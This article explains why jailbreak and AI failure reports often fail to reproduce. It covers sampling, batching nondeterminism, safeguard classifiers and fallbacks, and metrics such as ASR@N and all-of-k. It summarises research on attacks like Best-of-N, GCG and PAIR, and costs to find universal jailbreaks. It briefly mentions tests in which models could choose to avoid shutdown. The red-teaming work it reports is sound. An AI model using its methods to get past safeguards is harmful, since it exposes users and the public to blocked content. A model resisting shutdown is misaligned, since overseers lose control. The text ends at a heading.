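# Making AI jailbreak and failure reports reproducible

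## What a jailbreak report claims and why the result may not repeat

A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets an AI system to produce something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Academic researchers, company testers and hobbyists look for jailbreaks in chatbots and other products that run on large language models, which are programs that generate text one fragment at a time. A failure report is a record of any unwanted behaviour by an AI system, whether or not anyone was attacking it. Developers need both kinds of report to fix their systems, and outsiders need them to judge how safe those systems are. Unlike most ordinary software bugs, a jailbreak often doesn't recur when someone follows the reporter's steps.

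Suppose a tester sends a prompt to a chatbot, gets instructions that the developer forbids, and posts a screenshot. The developer enters the same prompt into the same product and gets a refusal. Onlookers may suspect that the tester faked the image or that the developer quietly patched the hole. Either could be true, but both parties may also be accurately reporting what they saw. The screenshot supports only the claim that one system gave this answer on one occasion, but most readers take it to show that the prompt works in general.

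### The path of one request

The target system is everything the tester's input passes through: model weights, system prompt, sampling settings, filters and tools. The developer's setup can differ from the tester's in any of these.

Before the model runs, the product combines the user's prompt with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which users usually cannot see), the earlier conversation, and any stored memories or retrieved documents. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, notes that if this combined text differs, the model call has not been repeated. A tester whose account holds months of saved chats and a developer on a clean account send the model different inputs, even if they type the same words.

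Many products also run a safeguard classifier, a separate AI system that blocks harmful requests or answers and that the developer can change without changing the model. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists a biology classifier that runs in addition to the cybersecurity one. Programmers see the same label whether a classifier blocks a request or the model refuses it, though Anthropic adds a category field that identifies the classifier. The user's settings determine what happens after a block. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, another Claude model will usually still answer the blocked request. In the chat product, users can choose whether a flagged message goes automatically to a different model or pauses the conversation, so two people can type the same message and only one may get an answer. That person may credit the answer to the wrong model. Inspect, the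 testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute, helps prevent this mistake by recording which model served each answer, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*.

The model's settings also affect the result, even when the tester leaves them unchanged. Claude Opus 5.5 runs at "medium" effort by default, while Opus 5 ran at "high", so "default settings" in a report means something different for each model. The software then samples an answer, which a second filter may cut off partway. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers that intervene while the text is still arriving.

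The last component is the judge, which is the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as a success for the attack. The judge is not part of the target system, but the reported result depends on it. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) give a hypothetical case of ten answers, seven plainly harmful and three borderline, in which an AI judge labels each borderline answer essentially at random. The judge could put the success rate at 100% on one pass and 70% on the next, with the attack and the answers unchanged. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, include this variation in their definition by modeling a jailbreak attempt as a chain of attacker, target model and judge, and treating every attempt as a new random draw from the whole chain.

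### Sampling, temperature and seeds

Of all these sources of variation, sampling is the one that developers put there on purpose. At each step a language model gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats. Temperature is the setting that controls how widely the picks vary. If token *i* has score *z_i*, its probability at temperature *T* is

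$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest score, and a high one spreads it out.

Suppose the whole answer depends on a single choice between refusing, with a score of 2, and complying, with a score of 0. At temperature T, the probability of complying is 1/(1 + e^(2/T)). This is the per-attempt success rate, *p*, which is the probability that one attempt with a fixed input succeeds on one request.

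| Temperature | Refuses | Complies (*p*) | Complies at least once in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 17% |
| 1 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 72% |
| 2 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 96% |

If the tester tries up to ten times at temperature 1 and the developer tries once, there is about a 63% chance that the tester gets a harmful answer and the developer gets a refusal. The dispute over the screenshot is then the most likely outcome, even if the developer hasn't patched the model and nobody is being dishonest.

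The table simplifies how real models behave. A refusal can turn into compliance at any token, not only the first, and raising the temperature does not reliably help an attacker. When Monteuuis and colleagues varied the target model's temperature from 0 to 1 on a small set of prompts, the measured success rate changed by up to 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) found the lowest compliance rate at the highest temperature tested, perhaps because the answers had become less coherent.

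In Larsen's main experiment, four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) answered each of 876 harmful requests 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. An AI judge labeled each answer as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. Among requests for copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the most common label, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were. The experiment used plain requests without jailbreaks, and the models were small, so the percentages may not carry over to attacks on the largest commercial systems. Still, the results show that a report that a model refuses a request may describe only one sampled answer.

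Computers pick tokens using pseudo-random numbers, which a formula generates from a starting value called the seed, so reusing the seed offers a way to repeat the draw. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model with the same seed, weights, context and arithmetic must produce the same text. At each step, both copies compute the same probabilities and draw the same number, so they pick the same token and start the next step with the same context.

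Someone running an open-weight model on their own machine can come close to those conditions, but a customer of a hosted service mostly cannot. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes "(mostly) deterministic" outputs from a fixed seed and a fingerprint that changes when the company alters its configuration. Microsoft warns that allowing longer answers generally makes them less repeatable, and Cohere warns that updates to the model may invalidate a seed. A seed is worth putting in a report, but it may stop being useful after the next silent update, a change to the target system that users are not told about.

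### Why temperature zero is not enough

On hosted services, the same prompt often gives different answers even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token instead of sampling at random. In 2025 Anthropic told its customers that results at this setting "will not be fully deterministic".

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, written by Horace He in September 2025, gives the best explanation so far. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ returns 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but it returns 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. Horace He argues that the standard routines for language models in use give identical results whenever they process an identical set of requests. He concludes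 that engineers were mostly wrong to blame the parallel processors inside a graphics chip, which may finish their work in an unpredictable order.

A server groups requests from many users into batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The routines that compute token scores add numbers in a different order depending on the batch size. Other people's traffic can therefore alter the last digits of the scores for the tester's prompt. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one scores higher, and every later token is then generated from a different text.

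He's test used a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, and a harmless request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman. A thousand runs at temperature zero gave 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the 103rd, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When He substituted routines whose order of addition does not depend on the batch, all thousand answers were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with an improved version of them. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that model-serving software has begun to include such routines. Exact repetition is therefore technically possible, but whoever runs the server, rather than the tester, decides whether to use them.

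This variation can sometimes change whether a model refuses, not just minor details such as whether it says Feynman was born in Queens or New York City. Larsen found that even at temperature zero, the verdict changed across five runs for about 5% to 12% of the harmful requests, although some of this was the judge changing its label rather than the model changing its answer. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the effect on individual token probabilities was negligible near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A model will probably keep refusing a request that it refuses almost every time. Results are less likely to repeat for prompts that it sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, including jailbreaks that work only occasionally. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer are more exposed because, as the 2025 paper *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources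 of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found, small rounding differences early on can grow into different chains of thought.

The size of the problem also differs between models from the same company. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature zero. Haiku 4.5's answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time, while Sonnet 4.6's matched only 58.5% of the time.

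On some newer systems, the tester cannot set the temperature to zero. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a request sets any temperature other than the default, so the tester can at least see that the setting was rejected. But OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models, says that temperature settings for Claude Sonnet 5 "will be silently ignored". Agno, which makes a programming library for AI agents, disclosed in 2026 that its library had been dropping an explicit zero and using a default near 1 instead. A jailbreak report that lists "temperature 0" may therefore give the setting the tester requested rather than the one the model used.

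### What "reproducible" can mean

A developer who enters the prompt once and checks for the same harmful text is using the strictest standard of reproduction. For most purposes it is a poor standard, because a harmful answer in different words is still the same failure. Even when the text does match, if the developer replayed a saved seed, the result helps authenticate the screenshot but doesn't show what happens under other seeds.

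A more useful test is whether the success rate repeats, even if individual answers differ. For example, if the tester reports that the prompt worked in 12 of 100 attempts, the developer runs it another 100 times and compares the rates. This test works despite random sampling and rounding noise, but it needs many attempts, a judge who applies the same standard to both sets of results, and a target system that has not changed between them.

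A developer deciding whether a repair has worked also needs to know whether the same technique still works when adapted. The original wording may fail on a new model version while a slightly altered one succeeds. Someone then has to decide how much the wording can change before it counts as a different attack. If a skilled tester spends a week getting an old technique to work again, the result shows that a weakness persists, but it also depends on a week of work that wasn't part of the original finding.

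Reports often blur this last point because they do not separate an attack prompt from an attack method. A prompt is a fixed text, while a method is a procedure for generating such texts, usually with random steps, so a second run produces different prompts. Monteuuis and colleagues describe a method with a published attack success rate (ASR) of 80% that produced a prompt which worked in only five of ten attempts. The figures need not conflict, because the 80% is the share of harmful requests for which the method succeeded at least once, and the 50% is the per-attempt success rate of one prompt it found. If a developer receives only the prompt, blocking that text leaves the method intact. With only the method, the developer can generate new prompts but cannot check the original result.

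### Failures with no attacker, and long agent runs

A failure report may not contain an attack prompt. For example, a customer says that a support system approved a refund it should have denied, or a programmer finds that a coding assistant deleted the wrong files. Nobody was running a test, so probably nobody recorded the settings, and nobody knows how many similar requests went well. Without that count, the success rate can't be calculated. It may also be unclear what the system should have done, whereas a jailbreak tester starts with a request that the system is supposed to refuse.

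Many such reports concern agents, systems in which a model plans, uses tools, takes in the results and acts again. Sampling matters more for agents because its effects accumulate over steps. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a difference of a few tokens determines whether a support agent looks up an order or escalates the case to a human, and every later step depends on that action. If each of 50 steps had a 98% chance of going the same way as before, the whole run would repeat only 36% of the time.

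The agent's environment can also change after the failure. A seed fixes the random draws but not the contents of a web page, database row or file. Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging the whole run, including the assembled context, every tool call and every result, so that investigators can play the recorded results back to the agent. Playback works only while the agent makes the same requests as in the original run. If it requests a page that it did not open the first time, the recording has no result to return, and the investigators must either stop or give the agent live access.

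Testers and developers could agree on all of this and still disagree about what a report should contain. Feng and colleagues favour ASR@N, the share of harmful requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds, because an attacker can keep trying. Monteuuis and colleagues would count a prompt only if it succeeds in every one of a set number of trials. People also disagree about whether to disclose jailbreaks through the system built for software flaws, with private notice to the developer and an identifier in the public CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, or to create separate rules for a model's behaviour. Another disagreement is about how long a finding stays true. The tester's screenshot shows the result on one date, and the developer may have replaced the model, the filters or both by the time anyone checks.

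## The case for counting any success within a stated number of attempts

Someone who wants forbidden instructions from a chatbot can ask again after a refusal. If the model refuses 99 times and answers once, that person has the instructions and can share them. Supporters of ASR@N therefore count one success in N attempts as a breach. They argue that testing each request once measures safety only against attackers who give up after the first refusal.

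Heavy traffic can expose rare failures even without a persistent attacker. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that safety tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Suppose a certain kind of request gets a harmful answer one time in a million. A test with 1,000 such requests has a 99.9% chance of finding no failures, but ten million requests to a deployed service would produce about ten on average.

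The case for counting any success is strongest when the attacker can recognise one. Someone who wants malicious code can run each answer and keep the one that works, but an attacker who wants a dangerous recipe and lacks the expertise to check it may not know whether to trust the one the model provides.

### From one request to a whole test set

If one attempt at a request succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. When the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

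$$\text{ASR@}N = 1-(1-p)^N$$

With *p* at 1%, ten attempts give about a 10% chance of at least one success, 100 attempts give 63%, and 500 give 99%. The formula fails if the attacker rewrites the prompt after reading each refusal, or if the provider suspends the account partway through. In those cases, a tester has to measure ASR@N directly instead of calculating it from *p*.

A test set contains many requests, and *p* differs between them. The tester has to apply the formula to each of the K requests separately and then average the results:

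$$\text{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right]$$

If three requests have *p* = 0.9, 0.05 and 0, their chances of at least one success in ten attempts are almost exactly 100%, about 40%, and 0%, so ASR@10 is about 47%. A tester who averages *p* first gets 0.317, and the formula then gives about 98%. This shortcut gives every request a 32% chance on every attempt, including the request that never works. Raising a *p* that is already high adds little to the chance of at least one success, so the shortcut overstates ASR@N whenever *p* varies and N is more than 1.

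Working backwards to a per-attempt rate fails for the same reason. If a paper publishes only the 47%, a developer who solves 1 − (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.47 gets about 6%, although the true mean is 32%. Three requests that each had *p* = 6.1% would also produce an ASR@10 of 47%, but their success rate would be very different at any other number of attempts.

| Attempts per request | *p* = 0.9, 0.05 and 0 | *p* = 0.061 for all three |
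|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 6% |
| 10 | 47% | 47% |
| 100 | 66% | 99.8% |

Real test sets vary in this way too. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues studied records of Best-of-N, an attack that retries randomly varied versions of a request, in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). The records covered Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. For any single request, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all requests, that chance fell much more slowly for most of the models. A small group of requests with very low *p* caused the difference, because once the easy requests have succeeded, almost all the remaining failures come from that group.

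### What a single answer misses

Many researchers use a lot of computation to improve an attack prompt and then check only one answer to it. In GCG, a widely used automated attack, generating that answer takes less than 0.01% of the computation. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, argue that checking only one answer makes models look safer than they are. They ran five automated attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 HarmBench requests, and sampled many answers to the prompts each attack produced along the way. Sampling more answers raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points for the same amount of computation, or matched the usual success rate with as little as a hundredth of the computation.

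Their results for GCG after 250 rounds of prompt improvement show how much the number of answers matters:

| Model | Success with 1 answer | Success with 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 2 7B with deeper safety training | 4% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B with the "circuit breakers" defence | 2% | 11% |

Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 with one answer but less safe with 50. Someone choosing between them based on single answers would pick the model that fails more often under repeated use.

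Beyer and colleagues also compared the prompts from each step of an attack with the first prompt. Of the attacks tested, only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently produced better prompts as they went on. An attack that checks an answer at every step can therefore seem to improve simply because it has had more chances to succeed. A report on such an attack should give the total number of answers the attacker saw, including those from early steps.

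All four models have fewer than ten billion parameters, and the researchers ran them without the separate filters that many commercial products use. The size of the effect on those products could be quite different.

### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Running 1,000 attempts on every request is expensive, so testers would like to predict the result from fewer. The obvious method, estimating each request's *p* from the attempts available and putting it into the formula, fails for requests with no successes so far. A request with a true *p* of 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing no success in 100 attempts. The tester would then record its *p* as zero, although at least one of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

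Feng and colleagues avoid this by estimating how *p* varies across the whole test set. They assume that it follows a Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two numbers, α and β, set the curve's shape, and a smaller α puts more of the requests close to zero. The researchers make *n* attempts on each request and find the α and β that make the observed numbers of successes most likely. A request with no successes then counts as one whose *p* is probably low, instead of one that can never succeed. For large N, the share of requests still without a success shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), which gives the forecast

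$$1-\text{ASR@}N \approx (1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

For example, suppose that 80% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.4. The remaining 20% should shrink by a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5, by the thousandth attempt. The forecast for ASR@1000 is therefore 92%.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two AI judges. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. The worst forecast was 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, two were too high and one was exact. Most of the errors were small, but underestimating an attack's success rate is worse for safety than overestimating it.

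The method also needs a reasonable number of requests. When the researchers cut the test set to 40 requests, the average error rose to 2.9 points. They warn that α and β describe one combination of attack, target, judge and test set, so a tester who changes any of these has to fit them again. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar model and recommends making more of the attempts on the harder requests, where small samples give the least accurate measurements.

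### Do the last requests hold out?

A forecast for very large N depends on the requests that almost never succeed. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describe two patterns. If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, the share without a success falls polynomially, in proportion to N^(−ν) for some constant ν. If even the safest request has some minimum chance of a harmful answer, the share falls exponentially:

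$$1-\text{ASR@}N \approx C\,N^{-\nu}e^{-\mu N}$$

Here C is a constant, and e^(−μ) is the limit that the probability of a safe answer approaches for the most resistant requests. When that limit is 1, μ is zero and only the polynomial part remains. With ν at 0.5, an attacker then needs 100 times as many attempts to cut the remaining share tenfold. If μ is 0.01 instead, the exponential part alone cuts the remaining share about 8,000-fold between the 100th and 1,000th attempts.

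In their experiments, plain repeated requests produced the polynomial pattern. Adding text from automated attacks such as GCG could produce the exponential one, apparently because the attack gave even the safest requests some chance of success. The pattern also depended on the model's strength. Under attack, Llama 3.2 3B clearly departed from the polynomial pattern, while GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to it.

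Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both patterns. He fitted his own forecasting model to at most 100 varied versions of each of 400 harmful requests, then tested its forecasts with 10,000 versions of each on two small Qwen models. His forecasts of the share of requests without a success were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. The Beta method of Feng and colleagues was off by a factor of about 1.7 on one model and nearly 2 on the other. In Biroli's data, the polynomial exponent kept rising with N, from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred. A forecast with a fixed exponent would then be too low at large N, which may explain why most of Feng and colleagues' forecasts were too low.

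Biroli attributes the exponential pattern to the limited size of test sets. Any finite set has one hardest request. After all the others have succeeded, the curve depends only on that request, and the chance that it has never succeeded shrinks exponentially with further attempts. When he drew random subsets of his requests, the switch to the exponential pattern came later in the larger subsets, as this explanation predicts. But he studied random variation and notes that his model does not cover attacks such as GCG, so Halder and colleagues could still be right that a strong attack removes the safest requests altogether.

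For now, the evidence supports forecasting to about ten times the number of attempts measured. At a hundred times, the forecast depends heavily on which curve the forecaster chooses. None of these curves suits a system that blocks some requests every time, because each eventually brings ASR@N to 100%.

### Rare failures across many users

ASR@N describes many attempts at each request, but a developer preparing to release a model also wants to know what will happen when many people each send a different request once. If request *i* produces the unwanted behaviour with probability *p_i*, the chance of at least one failure among *n* requests is

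$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

This risk comes mostly from the requests with the highest *p*, while forecasts of ASR@N at large N depend on the requests with the lowest. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, found that the highest values of *p* grow in a regular way as the number of requests increases. They convert each probability to the score −log(−log *p*), fit a straight line through the ten highest scores in a small test, and extend the line to the number of requests expected after release.

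To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured how likely Claude models were to give a specific harmful answer. They then used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Forecasts of the chance of at least one failure were rougher, missing by a factor of about 20 on average even with 1,000 test queries. These forecasts can warn a developer that a failure is likely, but they are too rough to publish as failure rates.

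The method also works for failures with no attacker. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and gave the model multiple-choice questions with an option such as avoiding being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose such an option were off by about five percentage points on average. The researchers caution that a model may behave differently when it is not choosing from a list.

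Their forecasts extended to at most 1,000 times as many requests as the test used, and a widely used model would require a much longer extrapolation. The forecasts also assume that people will send the same kinds of requests after release as in the test, but attackers who learn what works will send different ones.

### Which attempts count toward the budget?

Even "100 attempts" could mean 100 variations of a prompt sent once each or one variation sent 100 times. Suppose half the variations succeed 20% of the time and the other half never do. Ten different variations sent once each give a 65% chance of at least one success, but ten repeats of one randomly chosen variation give only 45%, because half the time the tester has picked one that never works. Biroli therefore reports the number of variations and the number of answers to each as separate budgets.

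Comparing different attack methods is harder, because some use a second AI model to write and revise their prompts. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives every method the same number of calls to the target. It counts calls rather than total computation because every attack has to query its target, and outsiders can count calls but cannot see how much computation a commercial model uses. Real attackers also have a limited number of calls, because providers restrict how often customers can call a model and may suspend accounts that send repeated harmful requests.

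They tested 11 published attacks with up to 100 calls per request, and the ranking depended on how many calls were allowed. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the TAP attack succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, while Best-of-N managed 43.5%. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N led, 96.0% to 91.5%. Feng and colleagues had found a similar reversal on GPT-4.1-mini, where Best-of-N's random variation started behind a trained attack and overtook it at the fifteenth attempt. A paper that reports results at only one call limit can make either attack look better, depending on the limit it chooses.

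Equal budgets also favoured simple methods. Averaged over five target models, Best-of-N reached 81.3%, beating six of the seven attacks that use a second model. The exception, ReNeLLM, reached 98.7% and needed only about four calls to the target on average, but it made many calls to the model that rewrites its prompts. None of the seven needed the fewest calls of both kinds, so He and colleagues report the two separately. Several of the attacks use earlier answers to write the next prompt, so their attempts are not independent and no single *p* describes them. Their curves must be measured directly.

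### Measuring the budget in dollars

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, measures what it would cost an attacker to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) count a technique as universal if it works on at least 75% of the 72 test requests in at least one of five domains: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and cyber. They assume the attacker keeps trying new techniques instead of repeating one request, and needs only one that works.

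The team combined 67 mostly public building blocks into 1,000 random attacks, and an experienced tester designed 500 more. Each attack started with eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half of them, the team tried it on 24 new ones, and those that again reached half went on to the full 72. These were the results for four leading models in July 2026:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
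|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The dollar amounts depend on the formula used. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok in its weakest domain, cyber. That figure appears to be total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The technical report also gives a fuller formula that multiplies the price of an attempt by the expected number of attempts per technique and the expected number of techniques, and raises the cost when the successful techniques are near-copies of each other. By that formula, breaking Grok costs $206 in cyber and $102 in chemistry, so cyber is no longer its weakest domain.

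The ranking of the models is more reliable. Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions in their formula, and in every version Grok was the cheapest to break, Gemini was next, and the other two were not broken. The announcement does overstate one result. It says the $58 attack works in every domain, but the technical report lists no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in biology.

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit for cases where the search found nothing. It is the same for Claude and GPT, and for Grok and Gemini in biology, so it reflects how much the team searched and can't be used to rank these defences. It also applies only to fixed attacks, because the team left out methods that adapt to the target's answers, although these can be particularly effective against the best-defended systems.

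### Does a large N make every system look broken?

Critics object that any request with *p* above zero will eventually succeed, so a tester who makes enough attempts can report almost any system as broken. This objection is fair when a report gives only a single figure at a large N. If every request has *p* = 10% on one system and 0.1% on another, both have an ASR@10,000 of practically 100%, but at ten attempts the first is at 65% and the second at 1%. Reports can fix this by publishing the whole curve from one attempt upwards, along with the budget and what counted as an attempt.

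A strong system can still score well when any success counts. Timm and colleagues sent each of 360 harmful requests to each model ten times, without a jailbreak, and counted a request as a failure if any answer was harmful. Grok 4.5 failed on 15 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol on one each, and Claude Fable 5 on none. Claude's provider blocked all of these attempts before the model produced an answer. Ten attempts would usually miss a failure rate of 1 in 100, but a consistent block like this can keep the count of failed requests flat well past ten attempts.

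The number of attempts in a test, N, should depend on how many an attacker could make. If a provider suspends accounts after a few flagged requests, the first ten or twenty attempts matter most, although an attacker with many accounts can make more. Someone running an open-weight model is limited only by their hardware, so tests of these models should use a much larger N. A larger N also gives the judge more chances to mistake a harmless answer for a success.

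Testers can let readers choose the budget by publishing the number of attempts and successes for each request. If a request succeeded *c* times in *n* independent attempts, the estimated chance of at least one success in any smaller number N is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{N}\Big/\binom{n}{N}$$

This is the chance that N attempts picked at random from the *n* include a success. For a request with five successes in 100 attempts, that chance is about 42% for ten attempts. Averaging it over all the requests gives ASR@N without assuming anything about how *p* varies between them.

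Developers can also use the counts to work out how many attempts a fair retest needs. A prompt that succeeded once in 1,000 attempts could still give a patient attacker what they wanted, but critics who want an attack to succeed in every repeated trial would leave it out.

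## The case for counting only attacks that succeed repeatedly

A report is of little use to a developer who cannot reproduce the failure. If a prompt works once in 1,000 attempts, a developer who tries it 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing only refusals, and may well close the report as false. Checking a repair is just as hard, because the model nearly always refused the prompt before the repair too. The developer would need about 3,000 refusals in a row to be reasonably sure that anything had changed. With a prompt that works every time, one attempt confirms the report, and one refusal afterwards is good evidence that the repair worked.

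Some bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, require or reward reproducibility. Microsoft pays for reports about its Copilot assistant only if the flaw is reproducible on the latest, fully patched version. 0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty*, which Mozilla backs, bases its rewards partly on how reproducible an exploit is. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty that covers prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that someone else's AI agent will read. To qualify, the attack must work at least 50% of the time. The program excludes ordinary jailbreaks, though OpenAI runs occasional private bounties for some of them.

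Reliability matters to attackers as well. Someone who plants instructions on a web page, for example, may get only one try at each visitor's agent. Monteuuis and colleagues argue that a prompt that reliably produces harmful content is "strictly more dangerous" than one that succeeds once by chance, which is hard to dispute if their answers are equally harmful.

There is also good evidence that many published jailbreaks succeeded by chance. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took prompts that had each produced a harmful answer and sent each one 100 more times. At temperature 1, the text prompts worked again only 30% of the time on average, the image prompts 25% and the spoken prompts 15%. For text, the average ranged from 46% on Claude Sonnet to 15% on Gemini Pro. Best-of-N stops at the first variation of a prompt that succeeds, and that variation has often succeeded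 by chance. The models date from 2024, but any attack that stops at its first success will tend to select such prompts.

### Two rules, opposite verdicts

Under all-of-k success, an attack counts only if the judge labels all *k* repeated trials successful. If the trials are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of passing is

$$p^k$$

The rule comes from tests of whether agents do useful work reliably. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds at a task in 75% of trials, and so succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time. Anthropic recommends measuring how often every trial succeeds for products whose users expect the same quality every time, and how often at least one trial succeeds for tools where a single success is enough.

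With ten trials, the two rules compare as follows:

| Per-attempt success rate (*p*) | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65% | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | nearly 100% | 35% |

An attack that works half the time will almost certainly count under ASR@10 but not under the all-of-ten rule. Even an attack that works nine times out of ten usually fails that rule. OpenAI's 50% threshold is far more lenient.

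The choice of rule can also change which of two systems looks safer. Suppose an attack succeeds 30% of the time on every request to system A, while on system B it always succeeds on 30% of the requests and never on the rest. With one attempt per request, both score about 30%. With ten attempts, B looks much safer by ASR@10, because A rises to 97% and B stays at 30%. The all-of-ten rule reverses the ranking, since A scores almost zero and B still scores 30%. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats a wide gap between the two measures as a sign that success depends heavily on chance, which is true of system A but not of system B.

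As with ASR@N, a tester has to calculate the all-of-ten rate for each request and then average the results. For three requests with *p* = 0.9, 0.05 and 0, this gives about 12%. Averaging *p* first would give about 0.001%.

The result depends on *k* as much as ASR@N depends on N. An attack that works 99% of the time has a 90% chance of succeeding ten times in a row but a 37% chance of succeeding 100 times in a row. As *k* grows, the average falls towards the share of requests on which the attack never fails. Someone can therefore make a system look safe by raising *k* until most attacks no longer count, just as they can make it look broken by raising N.

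The counts that let readers work out ASR@N also give the all-of-*k* rate, so testers who publish them don't have to commit to either rule. With *c* successes in *n* independent trials, the chance that *k* trials picked at random from them all succeeded is

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

*DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to measure how reliably agents resist attacks. If an attack succeeds in 45 of 50 trials, the formula estimates a 31% chance that it will succeed ten times in a row.

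### Ten harmful verdicts in a row

*The Great Pretender*, a May 2026 study by Monteuuis and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm, is the most detailed attempt to apply the strict rule to jailbreaks. The researchers tested four attacks (Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo) on five open-weight models from Meta, Google and IBM, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They ran each attack with five random seeds on requests from JailbreakBench, a public set. Two versions of Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or harmful, served as judges.

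Under a measure called Consistency for Attack Success, a jailbreak counts only if the judge returns a harmful verdict every time it is asked. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one cut the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. PAIR's success rate fell from 96% to 80%. The largest drop was for Best-of-N against the 70-billion-parameter model with the larger judge. The order of the attacks did not change, with PAIR first, TAP second and Best-of-N third.

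Raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 had a larger effect, lowering success rates by 15 to 54 percentage points. Crescendo's success rate under the ten-verdict rule fell from 86% to 32%.

Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that relying on a single verdict systematically inflates published success rates, and they recommend requiring more than five verdicts. They also want every paper to report the number of verdicts and the judge's temperature. They expect their method to support security benchmarks from MLCommons, an industry consortium, so it matters whether the ten-verdict rule measures what they say it measures.

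### Judge noise or an unreliable attack?

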